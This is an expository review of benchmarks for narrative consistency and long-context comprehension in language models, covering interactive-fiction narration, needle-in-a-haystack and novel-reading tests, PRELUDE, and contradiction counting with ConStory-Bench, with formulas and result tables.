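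Li and colleagues' own system, ConWriter, borrows from formal planning. For each scene, it lists what must be true beforehand, what the scene must change and what it must not change. A scene in which Ines opens the box would have "Ines has the key" as a precondition, so if she doesn't have it, the system should detect the problem before writing the scene.

### When a player controls the main character

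Interactive fiction makes planning harder because a player decides what the main character does, and the narrator can't go back and revise. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, ICML 2026) tests how well models handle this by turning the synopses of 100 films into interactive stories. In each, the player takes the part of one character and the model being tested narrates.

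On average, each story comes with about 17 starting facts, 15 plot steps and 12 commitments. A commitment can be a condition that must stay true for part of the story, such as a spy remaining undercover until someone exposes him. It can also be a rule that one event must come before another, or a goal that the story must reach.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays the character and tries to cause trouble. It might accuse someone without evidence, try to skip ahead or claim to have something that it doesn't. The researchers' online summary of *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* describes a story in which a guard has the only key. The player might steal it, break down the door or lie about already having it. The narrator can make an action fail but has to respond to it. If a player acting as Ines said "I take the key from my pocket" after chapter 7, a good narrator might reply that her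 pocket is empty.

After every reply, Gemini checks whether the narrator has contradicted an established fact, broken a commitment or ignored the player's action. It then reviews any problem it finds, and a confirmed problem ends the run. The survival rate is the share of the 100 stories still running after a given number of turns. A run succeeds if it reaches all the story's required goals, and otherwise stops after 100 turns.

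GPT-5.2 did best, with 42% of its runs lasting 20 turns. The table gives averages for the whole test. A run could end with more than one kind of conflict.

| Narrator | Turns completed | Share of plot steps reached | Contradicted a fact | Broke a commitment | Ignored the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 64% | 32% | 11% |
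| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 66% | 54% | 11% |

If r is the chance that a run ends on any given turn, and it stays constant, then GPT-5.2's result implies

(1 − r)²⁰ = 0.42, so r ≈ 4.2%

At that rate, the average run would last about 23 turns. The actual average was 33, so the risk must vary, either between films or over the course of a run. Only 3.5% of the six models' 600 runs reached 100 turns without a conflict, and most of those still left commitments unmet.

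Long survival partly reflects caution, because a narrator that lets very little happen has fewer chances to contradict itself. GPT-5.2 lasted longest but covered the smallest share of the plot. In the story based on *Iron Man*, it survived for 73 turns and reached one of the 13 plot steps, the same number as models that failed on the second turn. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, also outlasted four newer models.

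Forgetting can't explain all the failures, because the models contradicted facts that were in their prompt. In one run, an inflated raft was later deflated without explanation. Ma, Yan and colleagues partly blame models' need to reconstruct the state of the world from the conversation, but their prompt gives the narrator an up-to-date list of facts along with the commitments. The prompt may have caused some of the other failures, because it ranks advancing the plot above carrying out what the player attempts, even though ignoring the player ends the run.

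Some of the failures don't make the story incoherent. In the story based on *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, a narrator revealed Indiana Jones's fear of snakes earlier than the film does. This departed from the script, but it wouldn't trouble a reader who didn't know the film. The survival rate therefore measures faithfulness to a particular plot as well as coherence.

The difficult player accounts for only part of the problem. With a cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini's runs averaged 46 turns instead of 22, and it broke commitments in 9% of runs instead of 26%. But it still contradicted facts in 56% of runs, down from 60%, and no run reached all the required goals. With the difficult player, adding a memory system to the same model reduced broken commitments from 26% of runs to 4%. However, the narrator ignored the player in 38% of runs, up from 13%, perhaps because the memory condensed the player's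 actions too much.

The automated checks seem reasonably sound. Human experts reviewed 100 of GPT-4o-mini's results and disputed only four. The rate of broken commitments did depend on how strict the checker was, ranging from 26% to 41% across three checkers. All six narrators are now well behind the best models, so the scores are for an earlier generation.

A human author also narrated the *Iron Man* story against the difficult player and reached all 13 plot steps and every required goal in 19 turns without a conflict. In a second session, the author tried only to survive and lasted all 100 turns, but reached just five steps. This was one person and one film, but it shows that a narrator can keep a story consistent under pressure while moving it towards its ending.

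## What long-context reading tests measure

Researchers test how well a model reads long texts by giving it one and asking questions about it. If a good score is to show that the model can follow a novel, the findings about human readers suggest five requirements:

- Facts change along the way, and the right answer depends on the latest state, as when the key goes from Ines to Tomas to the river.
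- The answer depends on distant passages that have no telling words in common.
- Some questions turn on what caused what, and neither the order of events nor general knowledge gives the answer away.
- The model has to notice a conflict that nobody has asked about, as readers do when they slow down at Mary's cheeseburger.
- The model can't answer from what it learned about the book in training.

None of the main tests meets all five.

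### Needles in haystacks

The simplest design is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. A tester plants one sentence in a long text about something else and asks the model for the fact in it. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues, 2025) points out that the question usually repeats words from the planted sentence, so a model can find it by matching. RULER, a set of artificial tasks from 2024, tests a little more than finding one sentence. In one task, variables take their values from other variables, and the model has to follow the chain. According to *RECON* (2026), RULER showed that models could use far less of their context windows than developers advertised.

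NoLiMa, from 2025, removes the shared words. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, give this item:

| Sentence planted in the text | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years." | Which character cannot eat Brandade? | Stuart |

The model has to recall that brandade is a dish of salt cod and connect that fact with a sentence that shares no words with the question.

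This was difficult for models from early 2025. Pal and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning, correctly answered 95% of such questions in texts of 250 tokens but only 46% in texts of 32,000. Labelling parts of the text with categories drawn from the test's own keywords raised the model's score on the longer texts to 52%.

The best newer models do far better and make few errors on plain retrieval. Banerjee and colleagues used texts of up to a million characters (more than 200,000 tokens) and asked each model to cite the lines it had relied on. When the text contained two relevant sentences, Gemini 3 Flash cited each of them more than 99% of the time and GPT-5 at least 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main sentence 65% of the time and the supporting one 21%. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) reports that five recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude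 Opus 4.8, score close to the maximum on recall tasks with 512,000 tokens of text. Scores from different developers are still hard to compare. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) found that companies had used different versions of the same retrieval tests, and that outsiders had no access to one of Google's.

Stuart's diet never changes, so the item doesn't test updating. Adding a second planted sentence, in which he gives up being vegan on his doctor's advice, would make it similar to the Mary experiments. The sentence about Stuart also competes with little related text, because NoLiMa's haystack consists of unrelated snippets from books. In a novel, the line about the river would sit among hundreds of others about Ines, Tomas and the key.

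The question also signals that there is something to find. A comparison by Banerjee and colleagues shows how much this matters. They tested one prompt that asked only for an answer and another that also asked for the supporting lines. In texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, asking for the supporting lines raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 percentage points, so these models could evidently find more than they did when asked only for an answer.

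Another variation, which bears directly on fiction, planted a sentence that contradicted general knowledge, much as a novel might have a river that falls when it rains. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still mostly answered in line with the text, though they cited their evidence less reliably. GLM-5.2, an open model, fell from 79% to 72%. Each comparison used only 16 questions per model at each length, so small differences mean little.

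### Sums, salaries and cups

BABILong, published in 2024, adds changing facts. It scatters the sentences of very simple stories through passages from old books. In the stories, people walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. The model might be asked where the football was before it was in the kitchen. No sentence states the answer, so the model has to find the relevant moves and combine them. This is close to the box task with unrelated text added, and it does test whether the model keeps track of changes. But the planted sentences follow a few patterns ("Mary went to the garden"), so they are easy to tell from the surrounding prose.

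Pan and Williams (2025), in *Context Is Not Comprehension*, hide arithmetic in a story instead. Their worked example is

MAX(SUM(2, 1), 4) = MAX(3, 4) = 4

In the story, an engineer at a spaceport logs one crate of parts in the morning and two more later, and labels the total "Daily Cell Intake". The number three never appears. Later the story compares the Daily Cell Intake with four, and the model has to give the larger number. Actual test items contain up to eight such operations, each with at least four inputs, in about 10,000 tokens of story.

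| Model | Bare sums | Same sums inside a story |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 55% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 100% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 32% |

Unlike retrieval tests, this design requires a model to follow references to things it had to work out for itself much earlier. Readers of a novel do this constantly, with phrases like "what Tomas had kept from her". But language models wrote these stories and did much of the checking. A story that describes a median unclearly would lower every model's score, while the bare sums can't be misread in this way. The fall from 100% to 55% therefore reflects flaws in the stories as well as models' difficulty in following them.

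Short texts can also produce failures like these. *NEEDLECHAIN* (Moon and Lim, 2025) tests models on texts in which every sentence is needed to answer the question. For example, A received $320 last week, B earns twice as much as A, C earns half as much as B, D earns twice as much as C, and the model has to work out what D earns ($640). With 20 sentences, or about 200 tokens, GPT-4o was right 98% of the time when the sentences came in that order and 78.5% when they came in reverse. It was always right when it only had to find one person's salary in a list of unrelated ones. With 200 sentences, Qwen3-32B, an open model, scored 47.5% in forward order, 1.5% in reverse, and 99.5% on the list.

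The effect of order is relevant to fiction because novels often present an event first and its cause later, in a flashback. Most mistakes in the shorter chains were calculation errors, but as the chains grew longer, models increasingly left people out. When the order was random, they tended to leave out people from the middle of the chain of reasoning, wherever those people appeared in the text.

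The state-tracking tests of Yen and colleagues include following balls under cups as someone swaps them, keeping count of piles of coins, and working out what several lines of a computer file contain after a long series of edits. With 512,000 tokens of input, the same five models that had nearly perfect recall often did no better than a simple baseline on the cups, the coins and a simulated stock market, and some did worse. Those models are out of date, but newer ones have trouble with similar tasks. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on the easier versions of the tasks but badly as the difficulty rose.

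The cup results don't show how well models can follow a novel. Models that reason in writing had about 16,000 extra tokens for their notes, or one for every 32 tokens of input, so they couldn't write down every swap. On a text a quarter as long, one Qwen model reached its token limit at step 817 of its notes. The proofs about written reasoning suggest that a model needs notes roughly in proportion to the number of changes it has to follow. Raising the limit to 32,000 tokens didn't help on texts of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, but that was still far less than the input. The researchers also told the models not to use code, which could track the cups perfectly in a few lines, because many real texts can't be turned into a program.

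An ordinary plot has far fewer changes, so a model that loses track of thousands of swaps might still follow it easily. A model that tracks every swap might also lose track of a plot, because each swap in the cup game is explicitly described as one, while the sentence that puts a key at the bottom of a river may look like any other.

### Questions about real novels

Some tests use published fiction instead of artificial texts. NovelQA has 2,305 questions about 89 novels, sorted by whether answering them takes one passage, several passages or attention to a small detail. Pal and colleagues report that on the multiple-choice version, with four options per question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 90% of the single-passage questions right and 57% of those that needed several passages. Many of the novels were too long for the model's context window, so they truncated the books and dropped the questions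 about the missing parts.

NoCha, which Marzena Karpinska and colleagues published in 2024, uses pairs of claims about recent novels. The two claims differ slightly, and only one is true. For the Ines novel, a pair might be "Ines discovers what Tomas hid by finding the key" and "Ines discovers what Tomas hid when he confesses". A model gets credit only if it accepts the true claim and rejects the false one, so it gains nothing by agreeing with everything. If a is its accuracy on single claims and its mistakes are independent, then

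accuracy on pairs = a²

Guessing gives 25%. *RECON* quotes a now outdated score of 55.8% for GPT-4o, which corresponds to about 75% accuracy on single claims.

Fiction.liveBench tries to separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the question. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes its results, the test has 36 questions about 30 stories from an amateur fiction website. The questions cover what characters know, the order of events and things the story only implies. Fiction.liveBench cuts each story to several lengths while keeping the details that matter, so the question stays the same as the text grows. This is a good idea, but with only 36 questions, a model that scores 80% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so many differences between models or between lengths could be chance. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the test went up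 to 192,000 tokens when Gemini 2.5 Pro already had a context window of a million.

*Too Long, Didn't Model*, by Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, tests whether a model can summarize a novel's plot, describe its world and work out how much time passes in it, as a reader should be able to. None of the seven models tested remained stable beyond 64,000 tokens. Elapsed time is a particularly good test because a novel rarely states it, so a reader has to add up phrases like "the following spring".

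*RECON* objects that NoCha and similar tests use static documents, whereas an assistant at work has to handle facts that later change. This matters less for fiction. Although a novel's text stays the same, the situation it describes keeps changing, so a question about where a key is in chapter 20 also tests updating. But these designs don't guarantee that enough of the questions concern facts that changed.

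A more serious problem is that models may already know the books. Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *PRELUDE*, measured this by putting about 100 questions from each of several tests to GPT-4o without giving it any of the text. The last column of the table shows how far memory alone took it from guessing towards the human score:

(score without the book − guessing) / (human score − guessing)

| Test | Guessing | GPT-4o without the book | People | Share of the distance covered |
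|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniteBench, multiple choice | 25% | 77% | 100% | 69% |
| NoCha, public part | 50% | 80% | 97% | 64% |
| NarrativeQA | 7% | 36% | 64% | 51% |
| DetectiveQA | 25% | 51% | 94% | 37% |
| PRELUDE | 50% | 56% | 82% | 19% |

The NoCha figures here are for single claims, so guessing gives 50%. On the public part of the test, GPT-4o judged 80% of claims correctly from memory but only 68% when given passages retrieved from the books. Karpinska and colleagues chose recent novels to keep models from answering from memory, but each new generation of models trains on later text. The public part is also small. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025) lists 126 claims, or 63 pairs.

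Testers can check whether a model is answering from memory by asking the same questions without providing the book. If the score barely changes, the test has measured very little reading. The scores above for questions about real novels come from 2024 and 2025 models, or from models whose age the published summary doesn't give, so they don't show whether the best models of late 2026 have caught up with human readers.

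### PRELUDE: does this backstory fit?

Yu and colleagues designed PRELUDE to be harder to answer from memory. A model reads a short invented backstory for a supporting character in a well-known novel and decides whether it contradicts the book. Since the backstories are new, no website or study guide contains the answers.

In the Ines novel, the backstory "As a girl, Ines won medals for swimming" contradicts one plain statement in chapter 1. No sentence contradicts "Tomas trained as a locksmith", but a locksmith could open the tin box or cut a new key, so his months of silence would make little sense. To see this, a reader has to connect his trade with what he does and fails to do across many chapters. The reader also has to ask what would have followed if the backstory were true, which applies the counterfactual reasoning behind causal networks to a whole book.

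DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o wrote the backstories for 40 characters in 13 novels, including *The Count of Monte Cristo*, *Rebecca* and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. Four people who had read the books several times labelled the 795 items, spending about ten minutes on each.

| Label | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts one detail | 94 | Eustace in *The Chronicles of Narnia* was born in London (the book has Cambridge) |
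| Contradicts the plot, a character or the style as a whole | 267 | A general in the realistic *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* learned magic to march faster |
| Consistent, and fills a gap in the story | 270 | Sirius Black annoyed his parents by mixing with Muggles before he went to Hogwarts |
| Consistent, but a side story | 164 | Faria in *The Count of Monte Cristo* entered university at 12 |

Two rules kept the labels consistent. Labellers had to assume that the novel directly follows the backstory, which stopped them from inventing an event in between to explain away a conflict. They also had to treat what characters say as true unless it later turns out to be a lie.

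Yu and colleagues write that 88% of the items need evidence from several parts of the book. That matches the share of items without the "one detail" label (701 of 795), so the figure seems to include every backstory consistent with the book. Establishing that nothing in a novel conflicts with a backstory in a sense involves the whole novel, but it is different from connecting two particular distant passages, and a model can get such items right by failing to come up with an objection.

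The main score averages the F1 values for the two labels. F1 is high only if a system finds most of the items that should get a label and seldom applies it to others. On all 795 items, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 65.1. Three people who had not helped label the items scored 81.7 on a subset of 100. The next table compares systems on those 100 items and also shows how often they gave the right answer for a valid reason, as judged by people who read the explanations.

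| Who answered | What they had | Score | Right answers | Right for a valid reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Knowledge of the book | 81.7 | 82% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No text | 65.0 | 65% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No text | 64.3 | 69% | 43% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40 retrieved passages | 63.1 | 64% | 45% |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | Web search | 62.5 | 63% | 51% |

More than a third of Gemini's right answers came with faulty reasoning. Random guessing would be right half the time, so a correct yes-or-no answer reveals little about how the model reached it. In one case, a backstory has the warrior Taishi Ci rescue an officer called Wu Anguo, who gives him a famous treatise on strategy in thanks. The model correctly answered that this contradicts *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, but argued that Wu Anguo couldn't have served anywhere else because he appears in only one battle. The labellers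 considered the backstory contradictory because the book portrays both men as fighters with no interest in strategy.

Retrieved passages helped some models and hurt others. On the full set, GPT-4o's score rose from 57.8 to 62.9, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 65.1 to 60.7. Most models became more likely to find contradictions, often over minor details. In one backstory, a character's dying mother urges him to restore the family's dynasty. One model rejected the scene on the grounds that the ambition passed from father to son, because it failed to recognise a flashback in which the mother trains the boy for this.

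### How much PRELUDE's gap proves

No system in the study read a whole novel. The models had either no text, web search results, or 40 passages of 500 tokens each from books that average about 408,000 tokens, and the best-scoring model was given none of the book's text. The study therefore compares people who knew the novels well with models working from memory or excerpts. It shows a real difference in how well they could reason about these books, but it doesn't measure how well models use a long context. Most of these novels would fit in the context windows of current models, so someone could now repeat the test with the full text.

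A model can't have memorised the answer to an item about Faria, because the backstory is new, but its training data certainly included *The Count of Monte Cristo* and a great deal of commentary on it. The human score has a similar weakness, because the three people answered questions only about books they already knew. It measures how well-prepared readers perform, and someone who had just finished *Rebecca* for the first time might score lower.

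Then there are the labels. Researchers measure agreement between labellers with a statistic called kappa, which discounts agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

PRELUDE's kappa is 0.78. With two labels of similar frequency, chance agreement is about one half, so two labellers would agree on roughly 89% of items. That level of agreement is respectable for literary judgement, but a score far above 89% would reflect skill at predicting these particular labellers as much as understanding of the novels.

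Two backstories for Faria show why some labels are open to dispute. In one, he studies an Indian medical text in Goa and becomes an expert on poisons. The official label is "contradicts", partly because he never shows such expertise in the novel. In the other, he astonishes scholars by deciphering an alchemist's manuscript, and the label is "consistent", although the novel never mentions that either. The labellers presumably thought that a knowledge of poisons would have come up at some point, but that a youthful triumph need not have. A reader who disagreed would not clearly have misread the book. The example of Tomas the locksmith is open to the same dispute, because a locksmith may be more ashamed than anyone of losing a key.

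Some of the "faulty" reasoning may also be of this kind. The objection that Wu Anguo could serve only where the book shows him is clearly bad, but the official reason, that a fighter wouldn't own a book on strategy, isn't conclusive.

These weaknesses make the size of the gap uncertain, but they don't explain all of it. The people agreed with the labels far more often than the models did, and they usually gave good reasons. But every model in the study dates from mid-2025 or earlier, several generations ago, so we can't use the 17-point difference to judge how the best current models compare with people.

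### From a good score to an understood novel

The table sets the main tests against four of the five requirements. It omits unprompted notice, because none of these tests requires it.

| Test | Facts that change | Distant passages without shared words | Causal judgement | Safe from memorised books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack | No | No | No | Yes |
| RULER | No | No | No | Yes |
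| NoLiMa | No | One passage only | No | Yes |
| BABILong | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden sums (Pan and Williams) | Results build up | Partly | No | Yes |
| State tracking (Yen and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| NovelQA | Some questions | Some questions | Some questions | No |
| NoCha | Some claims | Often | Some claims | Only while the books are new |
| Fiction.liveBench | Some questions | Often | Some questions | Uncertain |
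| PRELUDE | Seldom | Often | Yes | Partly |

Models can't answer the artificial tests from memory, but these tests have no real plot. When a test does use a real plot, a model may have memorized the story in training, which would contaminate the result. An unpublished novel written for the test would avoid both problems, but testers would have to pay someone to write it and replace it once it leaked.

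To argue that a model which passes one of these tests understands the novel, one has to assume several things:

- It took its answers from the text it was given.
- It could reach those answers only by following the story.
- It would have made the same connections without a question to direct it.
- The questions are a fair sample of what the novel asks of a reader.

Models may answer questions about famous novels from training rather than from the supplied text. PRELUDE raises the same doubt because its best-scoring model was given no text. Needle tests, RULER and NoLiMa don't show whether a model can follow a story, because they contain no story to follow. BABILong and the cup game require tracking, but only of one narrow kind. PRELUDE's check on explanations shows that a model can answer even a demanding question correctly for the wrong reason, so there is a case for scoring the evidence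 along with the answer, as Banerjee and colleagues do. Fiction.liveBench is limited mainly by its sample, which has barely more than one question per story.

None of these tests shows what a model does when no question directs it. Even in the tests with planted plot holes, the model is told to look for an error, though not where. A better test would give a model the Ines novel up to chapter 20 and ask for something unrelated to the key, such as Ines's reply to her father's letter. Half the runs would use the version with the drought. If the model remarked on the key only when the drought was missing, that would show it had detected the conflict unprompted. Silence would be harder to interpret, because a model might detect the problem and still keep to the task. With an open model, researchers could also measure how predictable the scene was to the model, as they did with the cheeseburger.

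In defense of retrieval tests, finding the right passage is a necessary part of understanding a book, and there is good evidence that it is often the part that fails. Claude Opus 4.8 answered every question about a serial correctly when it had only the relevant chapters, but missed 15% when it had all the chapters so far. Banerjee and colleagues studied questions about news articles, where each question depended on two to four facts. A standard search that returned ten passages found at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions but all of them for only 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly from those passages and 86% when it had all the necessary articles among 20 irrelevant ones.

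The reply does justify running such tests. If a model can't find the sentence about the river when asked where the key is, it can hardly use that sentence in chapter 20, so a failure is informative. A pass rules out only one explanation for later mistakes. The search results also show why finding a single needle is too easy a version of the task. Finding one relevant passage is common, but finding the complete set is rare. To notice the mistake in chapter 20, a reader must know that the key was lost and that nothing has happened that could have brought it back, and no search can return a passage that states the second fact if the story never does.

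## Counting contradictions in stories that models write

A newly generated story has no answer key, unlike a reading test, so anyone who wants to count its contradictions has to find them first. In a long story that means reading closely from start to finish, and few people will do that for thousands of stories. Researchers therefore use a model as the judge, and the accuracy of their counts depends on how reliably it detects contradictions.

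### ConStory-Bench

Three of the writing systems described earlier, NSTAgent, NarraWorld and ConWriter, report scores based on the same test, ConStory-Bench. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built it from stories in seven public collections. They had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, turn each story into a request for a new story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Of the 2,000 requests, 751 give only a premise, such as a dog that must give up table scraps for a strict diet. Another 432 give an opening to continue, 422 give an outline to expand, and 395 give a beginning and an ending to connect.

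The judge, also o4-mini, looks for 19 subtypes of error in five categories. The examples here come from the Ines novel.

| Category | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Dates, durations, being in two places at once, effects without causes, broken causal logic, abandoned plot elements | Ines opens the box with a key that nothing has brought back |
| Characterization | Memory, knowledge, fluctuating skills, forgotten abilities | Ines, who cannot swim, dives for the key |
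| World and setting | Basic rules, social norms, geography | The river runs north of the village in chapter 3 and south of it in chapter 12 |
| Facts and details | Appearance, names, quantities | The tin box is now a wooden one |
| Narration and style | Perspective, tone, style | A third-person chapter slips into "I" |

The judge reads the story once for each category. It picks out suspicious passages, compares them in pairs, and explains each contradiction it reports. It must also quote the two conflicting passages, though the second is required only "if applicable", since an abandoned plot element may not have one.

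Readers can check the judge's reports against the passages they quote. Li and colleagues print five reports as representative, and in three of them the quoted passages could both be true. In one, a hitchhiker has been on the road since the age of twenty-one, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later says "About six years." The judge objected that ten years had become six, but the first passage gives a starting date of about 1990, so six years is right if the story takes place in 1996. In another, the narrator plays music beneath a ruined opera house and describes a night when the house was full of life, which could have been before it fell into ruin. In the third, the judge reported a switch of perspective, but the quotations show only a first-person narrator describing a cabin and another man's grief. The complete stories might still prove the judge right in these three cases.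 The other two reports, of blue eyes that turn emerald and of a gift of books with two different dates, look like real contradictions.

Li and colleagues also tested the judge on 200 stories in which another model had planted 1,000 errors. It found 550 of them, and 88% of its reports matched a planted error. Two professional web novelists did far worse, finding 14% on average according to the paper's table and 17% according to its text. They earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so their results say more about reading a hundred stories a day than about what careful readers can find. If the judge had the same success with errors that nobody planted, the real number would be

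reported errors × 0.88 / 0.55 ≈ 1.6 × reported errors

Errors that arise naturally are probably harder to spot, in which case the judge misses more than this.

### Two ways to score a story

A count of errors would favour models that write short stories. ConStory-Bench therefore uses consistency error density, where e is the number of errors in a story and w its length in words:

CED = e / (w / 10,000)

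This has its own weakness, because a clean story of 800 words gets the same perfect score as a clean story of 8,000. The second measure rewards length:

Q = w / (1 + e)

For each request, the researchers rank all the models by Q, then average each model's ranks over all the requests.

| Story | Words | Errors | CED | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and clean | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Long with one error | 9,000 | 1 | 1.11 | 4,500 |
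| Half as long and clean | 4,500 | 0 | 0 | 4,500 |
| Very short and clean | 900 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

The second and third stories tie on Q, so one wrong eye colour lowers the score as much as leaving out half the story. The first error halves the score, whereas the sixth error reduces it by only a seventh. Since most stories in the test have no reported errors, the ranking often depends mainly on which model wrote the most.

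| Writer | CED | Average words | Errors per story | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 | 3.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 | 7.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 4.90 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 4,949 | 0.18 | 8.45 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 13,393 | 0.53 | 5.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 | 17.59 |
| DOME | 1.033 | 8,399 | 0.84 | 6.94 |
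| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 18.07 |

LongWriter-Zero, a model trained to write at length, has more than twice Gemini's density of errors but still ranks above it. GPT-4o and GPT-5 make the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories are seven times as long. CED is good at showing this kind of difference. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Most of them made errors of fact and detail most often, followed by errors of timeline and plot. Most also made more errors when given only a premise.

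Li and colleagues define a model's CED as the average of its stories' error densities, so one error adds 14 to the sum being averaged if the story has 700 words, but only 1.1 if it has 9,000. In their worked example, however, they divide the total errors in five stories by the total words and get 1.83, where the definition would give 1.43.

The other detail matters more for long fiction. According to Wan and Chen, the released program counts how many of the 19 subtypes occur at least once, so three characters whose eyes change colour count as one error. A story can therefore have at most 19 errors, which limits CED to about 21 for a story of 9,000 words and to 1.9 for one of 100,000. Wan and Chen report both this "subtype" version and an "instance" version that counts every reported contradiction. The earlier comparison of NSTAgent with a rolling summary used the instance version.

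### Where the errors fall

Li and colleagues found that the number of errors grows roughly in proportion to the length of the story. The correlation between the two was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Proportional growth is slower than one might expect. If a story establishes n facts, the number of pairs that could conflict is

n(n − 1) / 2

A story with 100 facts has 4,950 pairs of facts, and one with 200 has 19,900. If every pair had the same chance of conflicting, a story twice as long would have about four times as many errors, or twice as many per word. Proportional growth is what we would expect if each new passage had about the same risk of error, however much came before. That is plausible, because a new scene usually touches on only a few of the facts established so far. A chapter about Ines's box could contradict earlier details about the key or the letter,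 but is unlikely to contradict the price of bread in chapter 2. Errors could also appear to grow in proportion to length if the judge misses a larger share of them in longer stories, and these data can't separate the two explanations.

The paper reports that contradictions cluster around the middle of a story, between 40% and 60% of the way through. Its table puts the average position a little earlier for most subtypes, between 34% and 49%. But an average near the middle doesn't show clustering, since errors spread evenly over a story would also average 50%. It is better to compare the contradictions with pairs of passages chosen at random, where the earlier passage falls on average a third of the way through and the later one two thirds. The contradictions the judge found come, on average, well before the two-thirds point. Models may state most of their facts early and contradict them soon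 afterwards, or the judge may catch contradictions more reliably near the beginning than near the end.

The two contradictory passages are on average 31% of the story apart for errors of geography, 30% for dates and 5% for perspective. In a story of 9,000 words, 31% is about 2,800 words, or roughly ten pages. Even the kind of error with the longest average range in ConStory-Bench is therefore short-range by the standards of a novel.

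The researchers also asked whether models are less certain when they make mistakes. They measured this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1, and four give 2. In stories by two small Qwen models, average entropy was 12% and 19% higher in passages with errors than in the stories as a whole. For the larger model, it was 1.28 instead of 1.14, equivalent to choosing among 2.4 equally likely tokens instead of 2.2. Li and colleagues conclude that the model "does not err unknowingly" and that high entropy could warn of an error in advance. But errors often involve names, dates and numbers, which are hard to predict even when they are right. A fairer test would compare wrong dates with correct dates in the same stories.

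They also found that errors of fact tend to occur in the same stories as errors of character and setting, and suggest a shared cause. Some of the overlap may arise because the judge counts one mistake in several categories. For example, when a bishop's name changed in one story by GPT-5.6 Luna, Wan and Chen's judge reported both a memory contradiction and a confusion of names.

### What happens in longer stories

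Wan and Chen wanted to use CED on stories of up to 100,000 words and found that it stopped working. They had judged complete stories that an early version of their agent wrote for 20 requests at three lengths.

| Target length in words | Subtypes reported per story | Subtype CED | Contradictions reported per story | Instance CED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.1 | 1.47 | 3.7 | 1.78 |
| 50,000 | 4.5 | 0.87 | 6.8 | 1.32 |
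| 100,000 | 5.1 | 0.50 | 9.3 | 0.91 |

Subtype CED fell by about 40% from 20,000 words to 50,000, and by about 40% again from 50,000 to 100,000. Some of the fall is built into the measure, because repeated errors of the same subtype count only once, however long the story gets. When every contradiction counts, the first fall is only 26%. Wan and Chen attribute the decline to the judge, which can't list every contradiction in so long a text. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the agent wrote more carefully in longer stories.

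To fix this, they keep the judged stretch the same length by inserting a marker before the last few chapters, about 10,000 words from the end. The judge still reads the whole story, but it may report a contradiction only if the later of the two passages comes after the marker. If the marker came before chapter 20 in the Ines novel, the judge would have to check the scene with the box and could use chapter 7 only as evidence.

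This works only if the judge can still detect contradictions with the early chapters. To test this, they planted 120 pairs of contradictory statements in finished stories, with the later statement always after the marker and the earlier one up to 101,000 words before it. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported all 120 and put all but one in the right category. In an earlier trial, a weaker judge found 93% in the shorter stories but only 53% in the longer ones. However, the planted statements were explicit and conspicuous, unlike the slip with Ines's key, where no sentence says that the key is still in the river.

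The same experiment showed that the judge tends to raise false alarms. The researchers also planted 24 pairs of statements that agreed with each other. The judge reported a contradiction of the targeted type for a quarter of them and some kind of error for 79%, mostly a change of style that the inserted text had caused. It classified each real contradiction under about four subtypes on average, so Instance CED counts some mistakes several times.

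Small changes in the instructions can also have large effects. At 10,000 words, the stretch to be judged is the whole story. When the researchers left out the marker at this length, the judge was still told to report only what followed it. Adding the marker nearly tripled the number of reports on 20 stories, while their accuracy hardly changed, and raised the share of confirmed mistakes that the judge found from about 38% to about 91%.

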